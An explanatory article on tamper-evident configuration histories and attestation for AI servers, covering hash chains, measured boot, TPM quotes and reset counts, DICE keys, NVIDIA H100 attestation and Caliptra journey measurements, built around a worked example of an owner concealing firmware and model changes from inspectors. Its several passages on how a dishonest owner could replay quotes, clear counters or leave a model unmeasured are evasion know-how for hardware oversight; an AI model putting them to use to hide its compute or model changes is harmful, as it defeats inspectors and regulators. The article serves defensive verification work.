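# Tamper-evident configuration histories and inspection records for AI hardware

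## What must a configuration history prove?

A configuration history is the ordered record of changes to a computer system's hardware, firmware, software and settings and, if the system runs artificial intelligence (AI), its model. In an AI server, the hardware includes accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that do most of the arithmetic of training and running models. Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a chip or board and starts before anything else. The owner, here whoever has physical possession and administrative control of the machine, can look up its configuration at any time, but outsiders such as a customer who rents the server, a regulator or a treaty inspector have to rely on records, many of which come from the owner.

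*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI chips by technical readiness and puts physical inspection among those that authorities could deploy now. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot run continuously. A configuration history is meant to cover the time between visits, using attestations and inspection records. Attestations are a device's signed reports of its identity and software, which another party checks. Inspection records are signed, dated statements by an inspector about one identified device.

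### One server, two inspections

Suppose an inspector examines a server with eight accelerators on 1 March and again on 1 September. In April the owner updates the accelerators' firmware from version A to version B. In June a technician replaces the board in slot 5. In July the owner loads a third firmware version, C, runs it for some days, then puts B back and declares nothing. In August the owner fine-tunes the model, training it further on new data, which changes its weights (the numbers set during training).

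Suppose an outsider has only what the inspector wrote down on the two days.

| Month | Event | What comparing March with September shows |
|---|---|---|
| April | Firmware A to B | A different version, but no date and no count of the steps in between |
| June | New board in slot 5 | A different serial number, if the inspector noted serial numbers in March |
| July | Firmware B to C and back to B | Nothing |
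| August | Model fine-tuned | Different weights, if the inspector could fingerprint them in March |

July is the hard case because the two snapshots would match whether nothing changed or the owner reversed any number of changes before the second snapshot.

These events affect the boards, the firmware and the model. The operating system, the accelerator driver and the security settings can also change. So can the prompts and software tools around the model, and changing them can alter what the system does even if every file beneath them stays the same. Attestation can cover many of these layers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service in which attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the packaged programs inside it, the commands that start them and the storage they can reach. The model server starts only after the graphics processor passes a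 check. A loader then compares the downloaded weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which cuts text into units for the model) with expected fingerprints before the model loads.

Someone had to build each part of that broad coverage. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that attestation covers a model only if the operator has set up the machine to measure it, and in many deployments the operator has not. On such a server, the August fine-tuning would not change the hardware's signed reports.

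### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

People can't alter a tamper-evident device without leaving a trace, whereas they can't alter a tamper-proof device at all. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, defines tamper evidence as techniques meant to ensure that tampering causes an irreversible physical change which a later audit can observe. Smith says engineers tend to treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and talk instead about resistance, detection, response and evidence. Smith's basic example of evidence is the security seal, but Smith warns that seals are often easy to defeat.

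In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest record-keeper from destroying or altering digital records in its own custody, and aim to detect the tampering instead.

For AI chips, Ansari arrives at a similar standard by asking who the adversary is. Companies avoiding licence costs would mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded groups might add selective physical attacks. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, although doing so chip by chip does not scale to thousands. Ansari argues that the sensible model against a state is the International Atomic Energy Agency's, under which a country's attack on its own equipment should leave evidence for inspectors to find later. This requires attacks to be detectable, which is a lower bar than perfect hardware. Ansari acknowledges that the argument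 is weak against a backdoor introduced at design or manufacture. Such a change would predate the first entry in any history.

Detecting tampering also requires someone to examine the log, as Crosby and Wallach note. Their scheme requires frequent audits and at least one auditor whom the record-keeper cannot corrupt. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, likewise says that a verifier has no effect on security if it files attestations where nobody checks them.

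### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for any input, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives, in practice, a completely different one. A measurement is a recorded hash of code or a setting, and a reference value is the measurement a verifier expects from an approved version. The Trusted Computing Group stresses that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code.

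A digital signature uses two matching keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign data with it, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly that data.

To build a hash chain, the record-keeper hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The server's three declared changes then give:

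- h₁ = H(April: accelerators 1–8, firmware A to B)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ June: board in slot 5 replaced)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ August: model fine-tuned)

Say the owner sends h₃ to the verifier at the end of August and later rewrites the June entry so that it mentions only a new fan. That changes h₂, and because h₂ is part of the input to h₃, it also changes h₃. The recomputed h₃ no longer matches the verifier's copy. Deleting the June entry or swapping it with August's would also cause a mismatch, so the verifier needs to store only one hash to check the whole record.

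The chain protects entries only up to the last hash the owner gave to someone else. If the verifier had received h₁ in April and nothing since, the owner could rewrite June and August, recompute the chain and present a version that fits. A signature does not prevent this when the owner holds the key. Crosby and Wallach's threat model assumes this situation, in which an untrusted party both writes and signs the log and can sign snapshots that contradict each other. However, a reader who receives two contradictory signed hashes can use them as evidence against the signer. Transparency logs, which are append-only logs that let readers verify old entries are still present and unchanged, make such contradictions easier to catch.

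These techniques are not new. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of AI agents' work, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's research on time-stamping. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) described a method that takes little computation and stops an attacker who captures a machine from undetectably changing entries made before the capture. If someone broke into an honest owner's server in July, the April and June entries would stay protected. The method would help much less against an owner who was dishonest from the first of March. For AI models, *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework called AuditableLLM that adds a chained entry for every fine-tuning step, though no standard format for such audit logs has been widely adopted yet.

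### Five things to prove

An outsider can rely on the server's history only if it establishes five things: who wrote each entry, when they wrote it, that nobody has altered it since, that no entry is missing, and that the entries describe this physical machine. A hash chain works well for detecting alteration if an outside party holds one of its hashes, under the usual assumptions that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Establishing the other four requires additional measures.

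Whether a signature proves who wrote an entry depends on who has access to the signing key. A valid signature shows that a certain key signed the entry. If the owner can copy that key out of the accelerator, the owner can sign anything in the accelerator's name. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, therefore say that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract or modify the keys that sign its reports.

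A chain fixes the order of entries but not their dates, so an owner could write an entry in August and date it April. Outsiders can help establish the earliest and latest times it could have been made. The verifier can send the device an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and require it inside the signed report, which shows that the device signed the report after receiving the number. An independent time-stamping service can sign the entry's hash together with the current time, which shows that the entry existed by then. *NovaFabric* adds a timestamp of this kind. The device's own clock is often no help, because many protected environments leave the clock outside the protected part. Even a signature made on 1 September could cover measurements from a start-up in August. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the values long before signing them, and that its state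 may change immediately after the report.

The July episode is a problem for completeness. A chain exposes the removal of an entry once someone outside holds a later hash, but it cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee covers events that someone has correctly inserted into the log, and they accept that a malicious participant can insert garbage. Detecting an episode like July's requires a recording mechanism that the owner cannot bypass. Entries can also go missing innocently. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports severe data loss in existing tamper-evident loggers under high load, and near-zero loss in the system it introduces. Overload is a more plausible explanation for gaps in a busy log of software activity than in a list of firmware changes with a few entries a year. Still, because overload is possible, a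 gap alone doesn't show concealment, and a dishonest owner can claim that the logger dropped an entry.

A configuration history must also prove which machine its entries describe. Otherwise, an owner could set aside one clean server and use it to answer every challenge. The usual defence is a private key inside the chip. *BOLT* (2025) describes a general procedure for accelerators in which this key sits in secure storage, such as fuses or read-only memory. The user sends a random challenge, and the accelerator signs a report containing that challenge, its state (such as the hash of its loaded firmware) and a unique device ID. The manufacturer then checks the signature and compares the state with a trusted configuration. Proving that a chip is genuine is not enough, because every other genuine chip of that make would pass the same test. The inspector therefore has to record all eight device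 identities on 1 March. When the board in slot 5 is replaced in June, its key is removed with it, and the history continues across the repair only if a trustworthy entry links the old identity to the new one.

### Who reports, who checks and who relies on the verdict

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the roles and concepts in these relationships and leaves message formats to other documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not an internet standard. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. The manufacturer usually fills two supporting roles. As the endorser, it vouches for the device's ability to measure and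 sign, and as the reference value provider, it supplies the expected measurements.

In the example, the server is the attester, an independent laboratory might be the verifier, and the relying party would be a regulator deciding whether the server may keep running. The server is also what RFC 9334 calls a composite device. Each accelerator can produce its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it, adds evidence about the layout of the whole machine and passes everything on. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adds AI-specific guidance to security controls from the US standards agency NIST, calls for accelerators whose signed start-up measurements an outsider can verify without trusting the host computer. With such accelerators, a dishonest host could not forge the report from slot 5, but it might still leave that report out, so the verifier needs the list of eight identities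 from March to notice the omission.

In RFC 9334's "passport" model, the attester gets a verdict from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The difference matters for a configuration history because an owner who carries the verdicts can withhold a bad one. The RFC also allows one organisation to play several roles, but if the owner also runs the verifier, the regulator still has to take the owner's word.

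Sokolov uses an aviation comparison to explain why this separation matters. A crew writes its own logbook, so even a careful, tamper-evident logbook is only as credible as the crew. A flight recorder comes sealed from its manufacturer, records throughout the flight, and is opened later under an independent investigator's supervision. People trust it because parties other than the operator control both the sealing and the reading. Software that logs its own configuration is like the logbook because, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". A measurement that a vendor's hardware signs and an outside verifier reads is closer to the recorder. The operator's own log is still useful because it can record who approved the August fine-tuning and why, which a hash of the new weights cannot show.

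Sokolov also combined the two on a single workstation, tying a signed record of an AI agent's action to a signed report on the platform's state. The check accepted a good state with a fresh nonce. When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature stayed valid but the check detected the mismatch. It also caught an old report replayed against a new nonce and a forged action record attached to a genuine report. This small demonstration shows that the protocol works, but not how well real hardware resists attacks by its owner, because the security chip was emulated in software and the "model" was a placeholder value.

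Sokolov concedes that even with real hardware, trust depends on the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. The Trusted Computing Group sees a lower risk of collusion where the vendor and cloud operator are separate companies, but observes that cloud providers increasingly manufacture their own silicon. Those providers would be endorsing hardware they also operate. The group also considers a government that compels a provider to deploy compromised software, and finds that opaque hashes have no significance in that case. A matching hash would confirm only that the server runs the build the government ordered.

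## How does a machine record what it is running?

Measured boot hashes each program before it runs, because a modified program asked to report its own hash could report the original's instead. Computers start up in stages. Typically, a small program in permanent memory starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), which starts everything else. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next and records the hash in protected storage before handing over control. A modified bootloader can record a false hash for the kernel, but it can't hide its own modification, because the previous stage has already recorded the bootloader's hash.

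The same procedure can cover settings. *Measured Boot Design*, part of the documentation for Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source start-up firmware for Arm processors, says that the firmware also measures "critical data", such as the fuses that determine whether a chip is in secure mode and the counters that determine whether its firmware is up to date. Nothing measures the first stage of start-up, which the design treats as trustworthy because nobody can change it. This stage is the root of trust, the small component whose measurements and signatures everything else relies on.

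Measured boot records which software starts but doesn't block any of it. Secure boot does the blocking. Each stage checks a signature on the next and doesn't start it if the check fails. A machine can use both, so that secure boot keeps out software the approved signer never signed and measured boot shows which of the signed versions started.

### Extending a register

The protected storage is often a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can also hold keys and sign data. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means hashing the old value together with the new measurement:

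new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Every earlier measurement therefore affects the current value, and software can't remove or overwrite earlier measurements. The registers that hold start-up measurements reset only when the machine restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses numbers below 1,000 as measurements and replaces the hash function with a much simpler rule. The rule multiplies the old value by 17, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. A three-stage start-up might look like this.

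| Stage measured | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 214 | 17 × 0 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 603 | 17 × 214 + 603 = 4,241 | 241 |
| Accelerator driver | 58 | 17 × 241 + 58 = 4,155 | 155 |

If the owner modifies the kernel so that its measurement becomes 604, the register ends at 172 instead of 155. If both files are unchanged but the driver's measurement is recorded before the kernel's, the register ends at 435. The order matters for security because a program that starts early can interfere with whatever starts after it. A monitoring tool that loads before the driver can watch it, but a hostile driver that loads first might disable the tool.

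The simple rule is weak because an owner whose register stood at 172 could extend it with 231 and get back to 155. With SHA-256, a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that leads to a chosen value.

### Replaying the event log

The final value doesn't show which measurements produced it, so the machine also keeps an event log, a list of the measurements in order. The log can sit in ordinary memory where the owner can edit it. To check it, the verifier starts from zero, repeats the extension for every entry and compares the result with the register. If the owner ran the modified kernel but changed its log entry from 604 back to 603, the replay would give 155 while the register held 172. If the two values agree, the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value to see which component changed.

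The replay uses only the measurements, so a matching result doesn't prove that the labels beside them are correct. The open-source project systemd, whose software starts and manages services on many Linux systems, publishes a list of what it measures and how each item appears in the log. For the boot menu's settings file, the label is the file's name and the hash covers only the file's contents, so someone could change the label without affecting the replay. For the kernel's command line (the options it receives at start-up), the label is the full text that was hashed, so the verifier can check the label by hashing it and comparing the result with the recorded measurement.

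The list also indicates how much a Linux server can record. Before the kernel starts, systemd measures the kernel image section by section, the kernel's command line and any extra processor microcode. Later it measures the machine's ID, the identity of the main file systems and each user's first login since start-up. It uses several registers, so a changed command line can alter one register without affecting the kernel image's register.

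These measurements have gaps. A computer's firmware is supposed to measure the description of its hardware, but the systemd developers found that many machines don't, and their software now measures the description again. The file-system measurement covers identifiers such as the type and label but not the files, so an owner could replace a file on the same disk without changing the measurement. Linux can cover the contents of a read-only disk image by measuring the top hash of a tree of hashes over the whole image, but only if the owner sets up the system that way.

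systemd creates some extra registers in the TPM's general storage, where anyone with access to the TPM can delete and recreate them. An owner could therefore reset one and fill it with a false sequence of measurements. To prevent this, systemd records each register's name in an ordinary register early in the start-up and allows the first write only at that stage.

### Signed quotes

An outsider can't rely on the owner to report a register's contents truthfully, so the TPM signs the values itself. The verifier sends a nonce, the unpredictable number described earlier. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with its attestation key to produce a quote. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the event log to confirm that it produces the signed values, and compares the log's entries with the reference values.

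Suppose the owner saves a valid quote on 1 March and loads different software in April. When the verifier next asks for a quote, the owner could send the March one. Its signature would still be valid, but the verifier would reject it because it contains March's nonce. Sokolov notes that RFC 9334 also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks and epoch identifiers, which are values that many devices receive at intervals and include in their reports. With these methods, the verifier doesn't have to challenge every device separately, but freshness is weaker because a device can reuse a report until the time window closes.

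A quote describes the machine at one moment, so recording changes between quotes takes further mechanisms. A TPM on the motherboard also mainly covers the host computer. Each accelerator starts its own firmware and needs its own way to measure that firmware and sign the measurements.

### Keys that change with the firmware

Many chips have no access to a TPM. For these, the industry body that specifies the TPM designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), in which a chip's keys depend on the firmware it starts. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this as one acceptable formula:

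device identifier = H(device secret ‖ H(first code))

The device secret is unique to the chip, and the first code is whatever runs immediately after the engine. When the chip resets, the engine reads the secret, hashes the first code, combines the two into the identifier and erases any remnants of the secret from memory. It then blocks access to the secret until the next reset, starts the code and passes it the identifier. The specification also permits a keyed hash, which protects the secret better.

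If someone replaces the first code with malware, the malware gets a different identifier and can't compute the old one. A security patch has the same effect. The Trusted Computing Group gives both examples, which show that a new identifier reveals that the code changed but not whether the change was harmful.

Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed design from an open-source project for embedded software, extends this to later stages of start-up. Each stage derives a secret for the next one from its own secret and five inputs: the next stage's code, its configuration, the authority allowed to sign it, the operating mode (normal, debug or recovery) and an optional hidden value. The chip turns each secret into a key pair, and the previous stage's key signs a certificate for that pair. Each stage must lock or destroy its secret before later code can reach it. The verifier gets a chain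 of certificates from the manufacturer through every measured stage.

A key that changes with every update is inconvenient for encrypting stored data, because the data would become unreadable after the update. Pigweed therefore defines a separate encryption value that is computed without the code and stays the same across updates. In the example, the April firmware change would alter only the value meant for attestation.

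OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an open-source root-of-trust chip with separate creator and owner identities. The chip gets its creator identity at the factory. It generates a new owner identity when it changes hands or when a tag tied to the owner's bootloader changes, and uses its creator key to sign a certificate for the new owner key. A record of these certificates could show a sale and some software changes. However, *Device Attestation* warns that an owner's update to the early firmware may invalidate the creator identity. Without a shared registry of devices, the next owner would then have to trust a certificate supplied by the current owner.

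Some manufacturers can update the DICE engine, and the Trusted Computing Group states that the identifier doesn't reflect such updates, so verifiers have to trust the manufacturer's update process.

### How an NVIDIA H100 proves its state

NVIDIA built attestation into its H100 accelerator as part of confidential computing. Confidential computing runs software inside a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, so that the machine's operator can't read or alter the software or its data during use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists confidentiality, integrity and attestation as three properties of these environments. To provide them, an H100 needs to work with a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor isolates and encrypts.

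NVIDIA has published few of the technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed them from NVIDIA's patents, talks and open-source drivers, and by intercepting messages between the software and the chip. It is still unclear, for example, which processor inside the GPU handles attestation, because NVIDIA named different ones in a talk and in its patents.

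At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent device identity key into the chip's fuses. Whenever the GPU starts, unchangeable code on the chip loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then combines a fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. The device identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

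Five certificates connect a report to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate contains the public key used to check the report. The four above it are the device identity certificate for the individual chip, a provisioner certificate, a model certificate for the type of chip, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest.

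Combining the accounts by Gu and colleagues and by Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, the check goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects the five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures up the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
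3. It obtains a report that contains its nonce and checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the graphics card.
4. It uses those identifiers to download NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests, which are signed files of expected measurements. It checks the signatures on these files too, again with its own copy of the root certificate.
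5. It compares every measurement in the report with the values the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

These measurements would be less useful if the host could rewrite the GPU's settings afterwards. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of the host's access to those settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in the H100's 16-megabyte control region from the host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned non-zero values. With it on, 0.02% did, or 1,042 positions. NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why these positions need to stay accessible.

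NVIDIA's threat model fits the problem of an untrusted owner fairly well. It assumes an adversary who controls the host, can flash the card's firmware and can move GPUs between virtual machines. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes denial of service, so an owner can refuse to produce a report, which leaves a gap in the history but doesn't create a false entry.

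In a rented cloud server, the verifier usually runs in the customer's virtual machine, and the customer wants protection from the host. In the example, the owner controls both the host and the virtual machine, so the outside verifier should send its own nonces and check the raw reports rather than accept a "passed" message from software that the owner runs.

Checks seem fast enough to run frequently. Schambach and colleagues ran 100 combined attestations of a confidential virtual machine and an H200, a later accelerator from the same generation, and measured a mean time of 1.16 seconds each. They ran the verifier on the same host to exclude network delays, and had to skip one signature check because their Intel processor was a pre-production model. A full check across a network would therefore take somewhat longer.

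### What newer generations add

Early H100 software allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine, a serious limit for a server that spreads one large model over eight accelerators. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several GPUs and encrypts traffic over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that it leaves NVLink, the faster connection between the GPUs themselves, unencrypted for performance reasons.

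The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink as well. Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Blackwell B200s. Serving models in this mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% with a good configuration and by 30–40% with standard software settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. The study comes from a company, Confidential.ai, and assumes the security guarantees hold. If its figures are right, performance is a weak reason for an owner to keep confidential mode off when serving models.

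Trusted I/O, a planned feature, would let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Today the software has to encrypt the data and pass it through an unprotected staging area in shared memory. Before allowing direct access, the processor's security manager would check the GPU's identity and measurements and pass the evidence to the virtual machine, which would make the final decision on whether to admit the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging areas for H100-generation and Blackwell GPUs, and Linux gained initial support for parts of trusted I/O in February 2026.

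All of this extends protection to more connections and GPUs, but the evidence in a configuration history is still a device identity, a set of measurements, and reference values to compare them with.

### The April update

On 1 March, the verifier collects a report from each of the eight accelerators, assumed here to be H100s, and stores the certificates and measurements. All eight reports show firmware A. In April the owner installs firmware B, and the verifier challenges the accelerators again.

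The device identity certificates are the same as in March, so these are the same eight chips. The version identifiers and some of the hashes have changed. The attestation keys may have changed too, because the GPU derives them partly from firmware measurements. But Gu and colleagues say only specific measurements go into the key, so an unchanged key wouldn't prove that all the firmware was unchanged. The verifier has to compare the full reports. If the owner missed one accelerator, its report would still show A.

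The owner's entry for April might be incomplete even if the owner was honest. Some GPU firmware is stored on the card, and some comes with the driver and loads each time the GPU starts, so an owner who installs a new driver may change the firmware unintentionally. The driver and VBIOS identifiers in the signed report help distinguish the two cases.

The reports also narrow down when a change happened. If a fresh report shows A on 10 April and another shows B on 17 April, the machine must have switched from A to B at least once between those dates. The owner can't make that switch appear to have happened in March or May by editing a log.

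### The model is covered only if someone measures it

The H100's reports describe firmware and configuration. They wouldn't show the August fine-tuning, because a model's weights are data that software sends to the GPU later. To cover the model, someone has to measure it into the attested state, just as they would a bootloader or kernel.

Software can do this by hashing the weights and extending a register before loading them. The owner could write a loader that hashes the approved weights and then loads different ones, but a measured boot that covers the loader would record the changed loader. The model's measurement is therefore reliable only if the verifier also recognises the loader and everything that started before it. (A publisher's signature on the weights can show where they came from, but the machine still has to prove which weights it loaded.)

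Schambach and colleagues built a Linux kernel module that measures an AI application and signs the result. The application receives its decryption keys only if the measurement satisfies the user's policy. This step added about 0.015 seconds to attestation, but the test used a program that did nothing except exit, so it doesn't show how long measuring a real model would take. A hash of the application would cover the model's weights only if they were included in the hashed data.

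Sokolov's experiment from the previous section recorded a simulated start-up in four registers of the emulated TPM, one of which held the placeholder for the model. To tie the AI agent's action to the state of the platform, Sokolov combined the hash of the action's outcome with a fresh nonce and put the result inside the signed quote. The experiment had four cases.

| Case | What Sokolov did | What the check found | Verdict |
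|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept the platform in its good state and used a fresh nonce | Valid signature, registers match the reference | Attested |
| B | Put a different digest in the model's register | Valid signature, registers don't match | Contested |
| C | Sent the quote from case A in reply to a new nonce | Nonce doesn't match | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from case A | Outcome doesn't match the quote | Rejected |

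Case B is the closest to the August fine-tuning. Sokolov considers it the most interesting failure because the operator's own log would look clean.

The emulation limits these results. An emulated TPM is an ordinary program, so someone who controls the computer could copy its signing key and sign any register values they liked. A real TPM is supposed to prevent this. Sokolov's verifier was also a simplified substitute that checked signatures, freshness and register values but not the hardware vendor's endorsements. The experiment tested only one route to each verdict and didn't, for example, test an expired endorsement. Sokolov names a real security chip, a full verifier and a measured model as the next step.

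Even then, the quote would tie an output to a platform without proving that the model produced it. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so a third party who reran the same model on the same input might get a different output. Recording the random settings would help, but rounding differences in parallel arithmetic can still change the result unless the whole numerical set-up is fixed.

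### Approved is not the same as safe

A passed H100 check means that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product and that its measurements match NVIDIA's reference files. It doesn't necessarily mean that the GPU runs the version the owner declared, because the verifier reads the versions from the GPU's report and downloads the reference files for those versions. If the owner declared an update from firmware A to firmware B but left one accelerator on A, that accelerator could still pass, because the verifier would check it against A's files. To catch this, the verifier needs a rule of its own, such as "only B from 17 April". The rule matters most when B fixes a security hole in A.

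Approved software can also have unfixed flaws. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential mode encrypted the contents of commands from the driver to the GPU but left much of the surrounding queue information readable and changeable. An attacker on the host might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. A GPU with this weakness could still match every reference value, because the weakness is part of the official design.

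A mismatch could come from malware, from a legitimate patch that the verifier's list doesn't include yet, or from a gap in the verifier. Schambach and colleagues ran into such a gap when their verifier didn't recognise some of the H200's measurements, so they skipped those and checked the rest. That was reasonable for a speed test, but an inspector who did the same could miss a modified component. An inspector who treated every unknown value as tampering might accuse an honest owner.

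A configuration history should keep the signed reports and event logs as well as the verdicts. If NVIDIA announced in October that firmware B had a serious flaw, a list of passed checks wouldn't show which accelerators had run it, but the stored measurements would, at least for the times when the verifier requested a report.

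## How can a record show every change since the last inspection?

A quote describes a machine at one moment. Suppose the verifier collects quotes from the host and the accelerators on the first of every month. The owner loads firmware C on 6 July and reloads B on 10 July. The quotes of 1 July and 1 August both show B, with valid signatures and matching reference values, so they do not reveal the change, just as the inspector's two visits did not. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the verifier checks the machine at one time and relies on it at another.

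Requesting quotes more often shortens the gaps between them, but the owner sees each request arrive and can still act before the next one. Hardware can help by keeping a trace of what happened between requests. For example, the server might have restarted, which clears the registers that hold start-up measurements. Its firmware might also have changed without a restart, or someone might have made a change and then reversed it.

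### Counting restarts

After a restart, a TPM can't report what the server ran before, but it can report how many times the server has restarted. *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial, lists what the chip signs: the nonce, a hash of the chosen registers, the version of the TPM's own firmware, and a block of clock information. The manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines the values in that block:

- The clock is the number of milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it.
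- The reset count is the number of full restarts since someone last cleared the TPM.
- The restart count covers lesser interruptions since the last full restart.
- The "safe" flag indicates whether the clock can be relied on not to have gone backwards.

In the TPM code in Android's source repository, a full restart adds one to the reset count. The TPM writes the new number to permanent memory, so the count survives a loss of power. Waking from sleep or hibernation raises the restart count instead.

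Here is what the verifier might see over the six months.

| Quote | Reset count | Rise | Restarts in the owner's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41 | – | – |
| 1 April | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 May | 42 | 1 | 1 (firmware update) |
| 1 June | 43 | 1 | 1 (operating system patch) |
| 1 July | 45 | 2 | 2 (board replacement and a second restart to test it) |
| 1 August | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 September | 47 | 1 | 1 (operating system patch) |

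The count rose by six, but the log records only five restarts. With just the March and September quotes, the verifier would know that one restart was missing from the log. The monthly quotes also show that it happened in July.

This doesn't prove that the owner did anything wrong, because a crash or a power cut can restart a server and a careless owner might not record it. A quote taken soon after the restart could help test that explanation, because the TPM marks its clock as unsafe if it starts up without first having been shut down properly. The clock value is weaker evidence. If it advanced by much less than the calendar did, the server was probably off for a while, but an owner can also set the clock forward.

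An owner can return the reset count to zero by clearing the TPM. The verifier would notice a drop from 45 to 0, but not if the owner then restarted the server 46 times before the next quote. Those restarts would take hours on a large server, so frequent checks make this harder to do. The checks don't have to be full quotes, since a TPM can sign its clock and counts separately, as Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* describes.

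The reset count has two bigger limits. It doesn't show what ran between restarts, and a TPM on the motherboard counts the host's restarts, not each accelerator's.

### Recording every version since start-up

Some chips can change their firmware without restarting, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification calls a "hitless" update. The specification describes an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, and it includes a mechanism for recording these updates.

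According to CHIPS Alliance, a device should record more than its current version because it may have run a vulnerable version earlier without restarting since. Suppose one device goes from version A to B to C without restarting, and another goes straight from A to C. Later, someone finds a security hole in B. If each device recorded only its starting and current versions, both records would list A and C, and nobody could tell which device had been exposed. The exposure might still matter, because without a clean restart, a problem that arose under B could affect C.

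Caliptra therefore keeps two kinds of measurement. The current measurement covers what is running now. The journey measurement, which the specification calls cumulative, is a running hash of every version since the chip's last cold start. Caliptra extends this value the way a TPM extends a register, and the verifier checks it by replaying the owner's log.

For other components of the chip, Caliptra also keeps a reboot counter that goes up whenever the component reports a reset or an update. The log lists only the updates, so the verifier fills in the resets by repeating the version that was running at the time. In the specification's example, a component starts with version A, resets once, updates to B and resets twice more. The counter reads 4, and the log has two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2. The verifier concludes that the journey was A, A, B, B, B.

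The H100 reports described earlier contain current measurements. Suppose instead that each accelerator had a Caliptra root of trust and was last cold-started in June with firmware B, and that the owner made both July changes without a restart. The simplified rule from the previous section (multiply by 17, add the measurement, keep the last three digits) shows the effect, using 320 as B's measurement and 711 as C's.

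| What happened since the cold start | Current measurement | Reboot counter | Journey measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Two resets, B throughout | 320 | 2 | 240 |
| B to C and back to B | 320 | 2 | 887 |

The current measurement is the same in all three cases, so an ordinary comparison misses the July change. The journey measurement differs in each case. If the owner's log contains only "B at count 0", the verifier sees a counter of 2, assumes two resets and expects 240. The accelerator reports 887, so the owner can't pass off the July change as two harmless resets.

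The verifier can search for C, which the mismatch alone doesn't identify. It knows that the accelerator started and ended with B and loaded one version in between, so it can try each published firmware version until one produces 887. If the manufacturer has published 50 versions, this takes at most 50 attempts. Three unknown versions would mean 125,000 combinations, which a laptop could still check quickly. If nothing matches, the accelerator probably ran firmware that the manufacturer never published.

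### Could firmware C erase its own traces?

The specification considers the case of a bad version of Caliptra's own firmware. A verifier wants to know whether a device has run that version at any time since the cold start. In terms of the July example, C is bad, B is good, and the device is running B again when the verifier asks.

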